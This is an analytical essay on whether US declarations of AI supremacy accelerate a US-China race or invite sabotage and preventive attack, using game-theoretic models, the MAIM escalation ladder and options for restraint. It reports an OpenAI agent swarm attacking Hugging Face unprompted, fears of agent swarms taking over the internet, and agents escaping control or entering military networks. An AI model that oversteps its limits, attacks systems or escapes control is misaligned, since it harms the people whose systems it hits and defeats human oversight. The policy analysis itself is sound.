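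China shows no sign of doing what Goldstein and Salib predict. Cheng thinks Xi would hesitate to authorize commanders in advance to launch, because he has concentrated power in himself and doubts the military's reliability. Richter and Tom also think automated retaliation is unlikely. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. North Korea comes closest to the prediction. Its law requires an automatic strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command, but it passed that law in 2022.

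## Have the declared aims sped up the AI race or made preventive attack likelier?

A rival that fears American AI can respond by speeding up its own AI work or trying to stop the Americans before they finish, rather than by building more missiles. Whether a declaration makes either response more likely depends on what the rival would gain by holding back and how much of America's progress it can see.

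### Two games

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two versions of this choice.

| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if the other country is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A country that puts the chance at 55 percent expects 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.65 points from holding back and 2.55 from racing, so it holds back. Suppose the other country then declares that it wants supremacy, and racers are one and a half times as likely as other countries to say so, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. Trust falls from 55 to 45 percent, which lowers the expected score to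 2.35 points for holding back and 2.45 for racing, so the listener races. The declaring country then has to race too, even if it was only boasting, and each gets 2 points instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more whatever the other country does. Both would race anyway, so the declaration changes nothing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a country that understood the dangers would prefer that nobody raced. They start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would overpower any military and that governments know this. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that powerful would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge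 could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are more lopsided than those in the table: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Under these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. A declaration would lower a government's estimate of that chance from 55 percent to below 11 percent only if racers were nearly ten times as likely as others to make it. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, ordinary boasting should therefore do little harm between governments that understand those dangers.

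But governments may not see the dangers that way. In another of their examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that China is 20 percent likely to build it if the United States doesn't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. If they had put China's chance at 5 percent, they would have waited. A Chinese declaration that raised their estimate from 5 to 20 percent could therefore lead the United States to race.

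### What decides which game it is?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, work out when each game applies. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war. When only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

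(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. If the shared loss is larger than that gain, mutual caution becomes stable, as in a trust dilemma.

Suppose first place is worth 100 points and second place 40, and a cautious country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 points before subtracting the shared loss, *c*. If *c* is 12 points, both countries accelerate. If *c* is more than 18, caution is the better choice for a country that thinks the chance of the other staying cautious is above 18 ÷ *c*. That threshold is 75 percent when *c* is 24 and 20 percent when *c* is 90.

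Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and rewards, so their model can't represent a declaration that changes only one side's mind. But it does suggest how talk of supremacy could do more than reduce trust. Suppose Americans convince Chinese leaders that coming second would be worth only 10 points, because the winner would dictate terms. The gain from accelerating rises to 0.3 × 90 = 27. With a shared cost of 24, Chinese leaders would then see a prisoner's dilemma instead of a trust dilemma, and no promise of American restraint would persuade them to hold back.

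This makes claims about how much the winner would gain potentially more harmful than claims about wanting to win. Declaring only "we intend to lead" may lower trust a little, but declaring that the loser will be helpless could remove the reason to hold back at all.

### The "suicide region"

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, also has a winner-takes-all claim at its center. It models when a country already in a race would deploy AGI. Tan assumes that the winner gains everything and the loser almost nothing, but that both suffer equally if the AGI escapes control.

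Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, a country loses 10 points by deploying, and there is a 60 percent chance that the AGI is safe. Each country would lose 200 points in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30 points on average, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, so the country deploys even though it expects a loss. If each country would lose 2,000 points in a catastrophe, the averages become −750 and −800, and deploying first is still 50 points better. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because waiting gives no protection from it.

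Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 17 to 150 points, and a worse catastrophe widens it. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war deters more strongly.

The result depends heavily on what happens when a country waits. If both countries waited, neither would suffer a catastrophe, and zero is better than −30. Tan omits this outcome because he treats the rival's deployment as the default. He says his model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the decision to start one. The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. In this example, waiting would be better even with a rival about to deploy if the loser could count on more than about 42 percent of the prize. Countries that can copy or steal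 an advance within months may well get that much.

Tan adds that a country may hurry because it believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. If it thinks its own AGI would be 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 percent, a catastrophe that means a loss of 200 points adds another 20 points to the advantage of going first, and a worse catastrophe adds more. By this reasoning, which Tan also attributes to Amodei, the people who fear AI most could have the strongest reason to race.

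### Is China racing?

None of these models can show what China is doing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as though it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

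Their evidence on China comes mostly from news reports, blogs and other scholars rather than Chinese planning documents, and they could not rule out a secret project. They also cite an NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Some Chinese companies, such as Z.AI, openly pursue AGI, but this does not amount to a national crash programme, and Amodei's essays are likewise not American policy.

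If China had still not begun to race more than two years after Situational Awareness appeared, the American declarations had not yet produced the response that critics feared. Rendall and colleagues still warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that a race is under way. The clearest sign of Chinese urgency so far is the official pressure on companies to match Anthropic's Mythos, which followed a product release rather than a declaration.

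The declarations may have had more effect inside the United States. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Belief in the race can therefore speed up American AI work by weakening the case for safety rules, and China may later react to the faster work. It is hard to say how much difference this has made, because the industry would probably lobby against regulation even if China had no AI companies.

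### Chips and profits

American chip controls are a strong alternative explanation for any Chinese acceleration. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, well before the declarations. The controls slow Chinese companies by limiting their computing power, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry as quickly as it can. Xi's push for AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers is an understandable response to losing access to them, with or without American essays about superintelligence.

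A chip ban is also more informative than a speech, because American companies lose sales by obeying it. By the same reasoning, China should learn something when Washington relaxes the ban. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. A Chinese official might also attribute the loosening to Nvidia's lobbying.

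Companies had plenty of reason to hurry without encouragement from governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nine doublings are about a 500-fold increase, and most of those doublings came before June 2024. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could eventually be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. They also report that Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race. Google's closest competitors are other American companies.

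Profits matter even in a model of two governments. Abraham and colleagues also describe a game that repeats each year until someone develops AGI, with both countries earning returns in the meantime. Suppose the earlier figures hold, with a gain of 18 from accelerating and a shared loss of 24, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. A country would then abandon caution, even with a cautious rival, if accelerating earned it more than about two-thirds of a point extra each year, a small amount compared with the first prize of 100. Ordinary commercial rewards could therefore keep a race going between countries that would otherwise trust each other.

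### Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A country that cannot win the race might try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

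They expect states to escalate in stages:

1. Spies learn what the rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data or damage the model, so that it performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

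Their precedent for secret sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. They also note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the episode is also an example of a great power accepting a rival's breakthrough.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no state would start a project it expected others to wreck. They oppose the congressional commission's proposed Manhattan Project for this reason. Satellites could easily spot it, they argue, and China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

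In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided the argument into three claims and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones held. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American work by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent.

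The same estimates imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese sabotage and about a 17 percent chance that the United States would refuse to back down after it. In that case, two nuclear powers would be fighting over data centres. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat meant to prevent a race could lead to war.

Delaney mainly questions when and why China would act. An AI project does not become intolerable at any single moment, and the United States could expand its computing power a little at a time. China might also prefer to follow closely behind by stealing American models. He suggests that Russia has more reason to turn to sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

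*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify a war. Delaney notes, however, that the most powerful computers are concentrated in a few places. Both points can be right, since a few hackers might be enough to delay one training run even if stopping a country's AI industry would require a huge attack.

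Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players had accepted as a premise that AI would transform the balance of power, which real leaders may not believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They would expect either country to be more willing to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

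*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives for war: securing AGI's advantages for oneself and denying them to a rival. Whether either motive leads to an attack depends heavily on what leaders expect from the technology. The newsletter Import AI summarized the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It concluded that teaching policymakers how much AI could change the world might itself make war more likely. A government that publicly declares a goal of AGI supremacy teaches foreign leaders the same thing.

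### What a declaration adds when progress is hidden

Rivals can learn little about a data centre's purpose from the facility itself, so a declaration helps them understand the owner's aims, though not how close the owner is to achieving them.

A declared aim raises a rival's fears much less when the rival can check progress. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is seeking a decisive lead and, if it is, a 20 percent chance that it is close to one. They would then put the chance of an approaching American breakthrough at 8 percent. If a presidential order convinced them that the aim was 90 percent likely, their estimate would rise to 18 percent, even though they had learned nothing new about the technology. But if they could see that an American project had only a 1 percent chance of being close, the same order would raise their estimate from 0.4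 to 0.9 percent.

Whether 18 percent is enough to provoke an attack depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that losing to an American superintelligence would do China 100 points of harm. Secret sabotage would cut the risk by a fifth but do 3 points of harm on average, mostly through the danger of discovery, so it would be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 15 percent. Missile strikes would halve the risk but carry a one in ten chance of a nuclear war that did 300 points of harm, so they would be worthwhile only above 60 percent. In this example, the declaration is enough to justify sabotage but far from enough to justify missile strikes.

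A declaration could also supply the threshold that critics of MAIM say is missing. A government that doesn't know which advance in AI should trigger a response might settle on an event everyone can recognise, such as a president announcing a national project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race can avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals don't grasp what superintelligence means, can't see how close it is, or think they may win. When Americans say publicly that superintelligence would defeat any army, rivals are less likely to miss what it means.

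Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House volume on the AGI race ask whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in *Racing toward clarity* that faster development could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that unbridled competition risks disaster. If uncertainty is the main problem, reaching AGI sooner would leave rivals less time to guess wrongly. But a government that announced it was speeding up for this reason would be telling a frightened rival that little time remained to act.

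None of these works documents a state attacking another's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. Secret sabotage would be hard to recognise, though. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without software bugs, so a company might mistake an attack for bad luck. A government that had heard rivals described for years as enemies in a race might also suspect sabotage when an ordinary fault caused its most important training run to fail.

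## Can a state seek AI leadership without alarming its rivals?

The United States could try to lead in AI while convincing China and Russia that it does not intend to disarm them. The easiest way would be to change what American leaders say. Limits on sensors, weapons or AI itself would require a greater sacrifice, but rivals would find them more convincing, because a government planning a disarming strike would be unwilling to accept them.

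### Dropping talk of supremacy

An American president could keep promising the world's best AI industry but stop promising dominance. Foreign analysts could then more easily tell an economic goal from a military one. The change would not reduce American military strength, though the president would lose a popular slogan. Trump has shown no interest in making this change. In September 2026 he dismissed calls to slow AI, saying he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

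Even if Trump changed his language, Chinese readers might not believe him, and he could not control what others say. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. The article appeared in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. The Chinese experts in it argued that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse are both trying to contain China. A gentler speech would do little to change the minds of readers who agree with them.

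Trump's new name for AI shows how easily words can mislead. He dislikes the term "AI" and calls even today's systems "super intelligence", or SI. Russia's deputy foreign minister took his use of the term as a sign of American ambition.

### The dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

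China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this, and the two governments evidently agreed to talk without agreeing on what to call the subject. A spokesman said China respected the American wording, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. Two days later, another ministry statement still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and called it an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

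The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident. Without an explanation, Chinese officers might think the United States was preparing an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to notify the other country. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

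A government that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim an accident. The channel also doesn't address the main nuclear fear, which Chinese military researchers describe, that American AI could find China's missiles. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, which are dangers to both countries.

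### Promising not to threaten a rival's deterrent

An American president could declare that the United States will not use AI to threaten any nuclear power's ability to retaliate. This would directly address rivals' fear of losing that ability, and a president who made the promise would find it hard to also call for AI that can defeat nuclear deterrence. But the president would give up little by making it, and nobody could check it. In 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to stop aiming their countries' long-range nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could confirm that the other had complied, and crews can retarget a missile within minutes.

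At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin made a similar promise, declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in 1985, and the five largest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

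The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that it has no agreed format and need not lead to a treaty. The article also reported a pledge of closer cooperation on AI, which does not appear in the published declaration. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The summit therefore left open whether a state may use AI to hunt for another state's nuclear weapons.

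### Accepting mutual vulnerability

Accepting mutual vulnerability would go further. The United States would state officially that China can retaliate after any American attack, and that American policy is to leave that ability intact. American governments have long avoided saying this about China. To make the statement believable, the United States would also have to change its military plans, for instance by limiting Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

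In their joint statement of May 2025, China and Russia objected to Golden Dome and to what they saw as a quest for absolute military dominance, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They would therefore probably judge a new American policy by whether Golden Dome shrank. Because the missile-defence assurances failed, they would also want something that the next president could not easily undo.

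If a U.S. president publicly accepted China's ability to destroy American cities, allies such as Japan might worry that the United States would not risk those cities to defend them. Chinese leaders might also feel safer starting a conventional war over Taiwan. But if the United States could not disarm China anyway, the president would only be acknowledging a fact that both governments already have to plan around. The United States would give up much more if AI could make a disarming strike possible.

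### Limiting AI in counterforce

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Slovakia's Pravda reported in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* that it was unclear at the time whether talks would follow.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, called the understanding encouraging but nonbinding. He wrote ten months after the meeting that it remained to be seen whether later governments would follow it through. Xi and Biden's successor both agreed to the Shenzhen declaration, which did not repeat the understanding.

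The understanding was easy to reach because it required little of either side. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures. A promise not to do something nobody plans to do is a weak signal of good intentions. The understanding also doesn't limit counterforce, since a president could keep full control of the launch decision and still order an attack on missiles that AI had found.

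Shanahan considers it especially destabilising to use AI to watch other countries' nuclear forces continuously. A limit on tracking would deal with that danger. The United States and China could agree to keep underwater drones out of certain patrol areas, or to limit the number of radar satellites that pass over launcher bases. Each could see whether the other's drones and satellites stayed within those limits.

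The main reason to distrust a tracking limit is that neither country could see what the other's software did with images it already had. A ban on particular software would be even harder to check. Military leaders would also resist the limits, because satellites that can find a missile launcher can also find tanks or ships in a conventional war. But the United States would benefit from limits on China, which also wants to track American submarines.

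### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Verified limits on AI development would restrain the technology before anyone turned it into a weapon. Governments could cap the computing power used to train a model and check compliance by tracking advanced chips and inspecting the data centres that hold them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a milder proposal, and the response to it shows that a rival can see a threat even in a call for restraint.

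Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors, so progress might outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want to halt progress.

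His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
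3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

But Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

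Someone who wants a slowdown might also want chip controls, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to work slowly before Chinese companies caught up. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and then work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would be gone in two years, because the Americans would make one year's progress and the Chinese two. If chip controls first stretched the lead to 24 months, it would last four years at the same speeds. In its paper on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic had already argued that tighter controls could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would also help American efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

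### Why Global Times saw a hidden agenda

For China, the same calculation involves losing access to chips now, while the promised coordination would come later, if at all. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) describes a Global Times editorial that accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown once the gap had widened. The editorial cited three measures as evidence of a hidden agenda: the ban on chips and chipmaking machines, action against "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one), and tighter security to stop the theft of models.

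All three measures the newspaper described were in Amodei's essay or followed closely from it. But the newspaper went beyond the essay in claiming that the real aim was to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the global governance of AI. Amodei had proposed coordinating with China, though he placed it last. He might sincerely fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead.

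A rival cannot easily tell whether a state proposing a plan for AI leadership is sincere, because a state seeking supremacy would gain from the same plan. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the United States is aggressive. If aggressive states would propose such a plan 50 percent of the time and fearful states would do so 60 percent of the time, the proposal would lower the officials' estimate only to about 17 percent. If the United States instead offered to relax chip controls in return for inspections, and aggressive states would make that offer only 10 percent of the time while fearful states would still make it 60 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to 4 percent.

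Other Chinese commentary was less hostile to the idea of limits. *China Daily*, the government's main English-language newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It still called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier Anthropic report said that a laboratory that paused alone would achieve little, and that any workable pause would need participation by both countries and effective verification.

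State newspapers are an uncertain guide to what Xi thinks. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said the coverage seemed to reflect a strong belief that American laboratories want to keep China in second place, but not necessarily the concerns of China's leaders. Xi agreed to the new dialogue less than two weeks after the editorial.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, kept the condition that had caused the offence, writing in November that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would slow the technology that Aschenbrenner expects to defeat nuclear deterrence, but they would bind American companies under American law, and Congress could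 repeal them without asking China.

### What China would need to inspect

Outside evaluators could make a limit more believable, but Amodei's plan would give them access mainly to reassure Americans. His example, METR, is an American organisation. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on its reports alone and might ask to send inspectors. American companies would fear that those inspectors would steal their models, which is one of the dangers his plan is meant to prevent. Chinese companies would have the same fear about American inspectors.

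The two countries would also have to decide what limit is fair. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If both froze their capacity, the United States would keep a five-to-one advantage, and China would have promised not to catch up. If both had to stay at China's present level, the United States would give up four-fifths of its capacity. A cap on the size of each training run would avoid this problem by letting both train models up to the same size, but the United States could still do many more training runs.

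### The case against restraint

Critics can argue that Chinese researchers fear what American forces can do, and that the satellites, missiles and interceptors would still be there if Americans stopped talking about AI supremacy.

Restraint could also do harm. Allies may take quieter language as a sign that the United States is losing interest in defending them, and adversaries may take it as weakness. Beijing and Moscow might accept American limits without adopting their own. A US commission reported in November 2026 that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Stanciuc. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. If AI brings a decisive advantage, a country that held back alone might never recover.

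The objection is strongest against promises, and weaker against limits that both sides can check.

| Option | Reduces the capabilities rivals fear? | Danger to deterrence and alliances | If rivals do not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping talk of supremacy | No | Small while forces stay the same | The United States loses little |
| Promising not to threaten deterrents | No | Small | The United States can withdraw the promise |
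| Accepting mutual vulnerability | Only if military plans change too | Large for some allies | China may keep building |
| Limiting AI tracking | Partly | Moderate, since tracking has other uses | The United States can resume tracking after a delay |
| Verified limits on AI | Yes, if inspections work | Large if one side cheats | Inspections may reveal it, though perhaps late |

Dropping talk of supremacy would not resolve a rival's concern about American capabilities, but it need not weaken deterrence or worry allies. A rival can see American submarines and data centres without hearing a speech about them. The United States can also tell China exactly what it would do if China attacked Japan, which would reassure Tokyo more than a promise to win the AI race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough technological and military strength to deter aggression,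 but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Seeking enough strength to deter aggression would still allow an American lead in AI without requiring China to become helpless.

Limits on tracking would address more of the objection, because they would restrict the means of finding a rival's missiles and each country could stop complying if the other cheated. They would leave existing missiles and interceptors in place. Verified limits on AI would do the most to reduce future threats, but they require more access than either government has offered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA.

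By Kydd's reasoning, the two governments should begin by each giving up something that matters but that it could survive losing. The United States might keep its underwater drones out of one Chinese patrol area for a year if China switched off some of the sensors it uses to look for American submarines. Each navy could check part of the bargain with equipment it already has. Both presidents could still seek to lead in AI.
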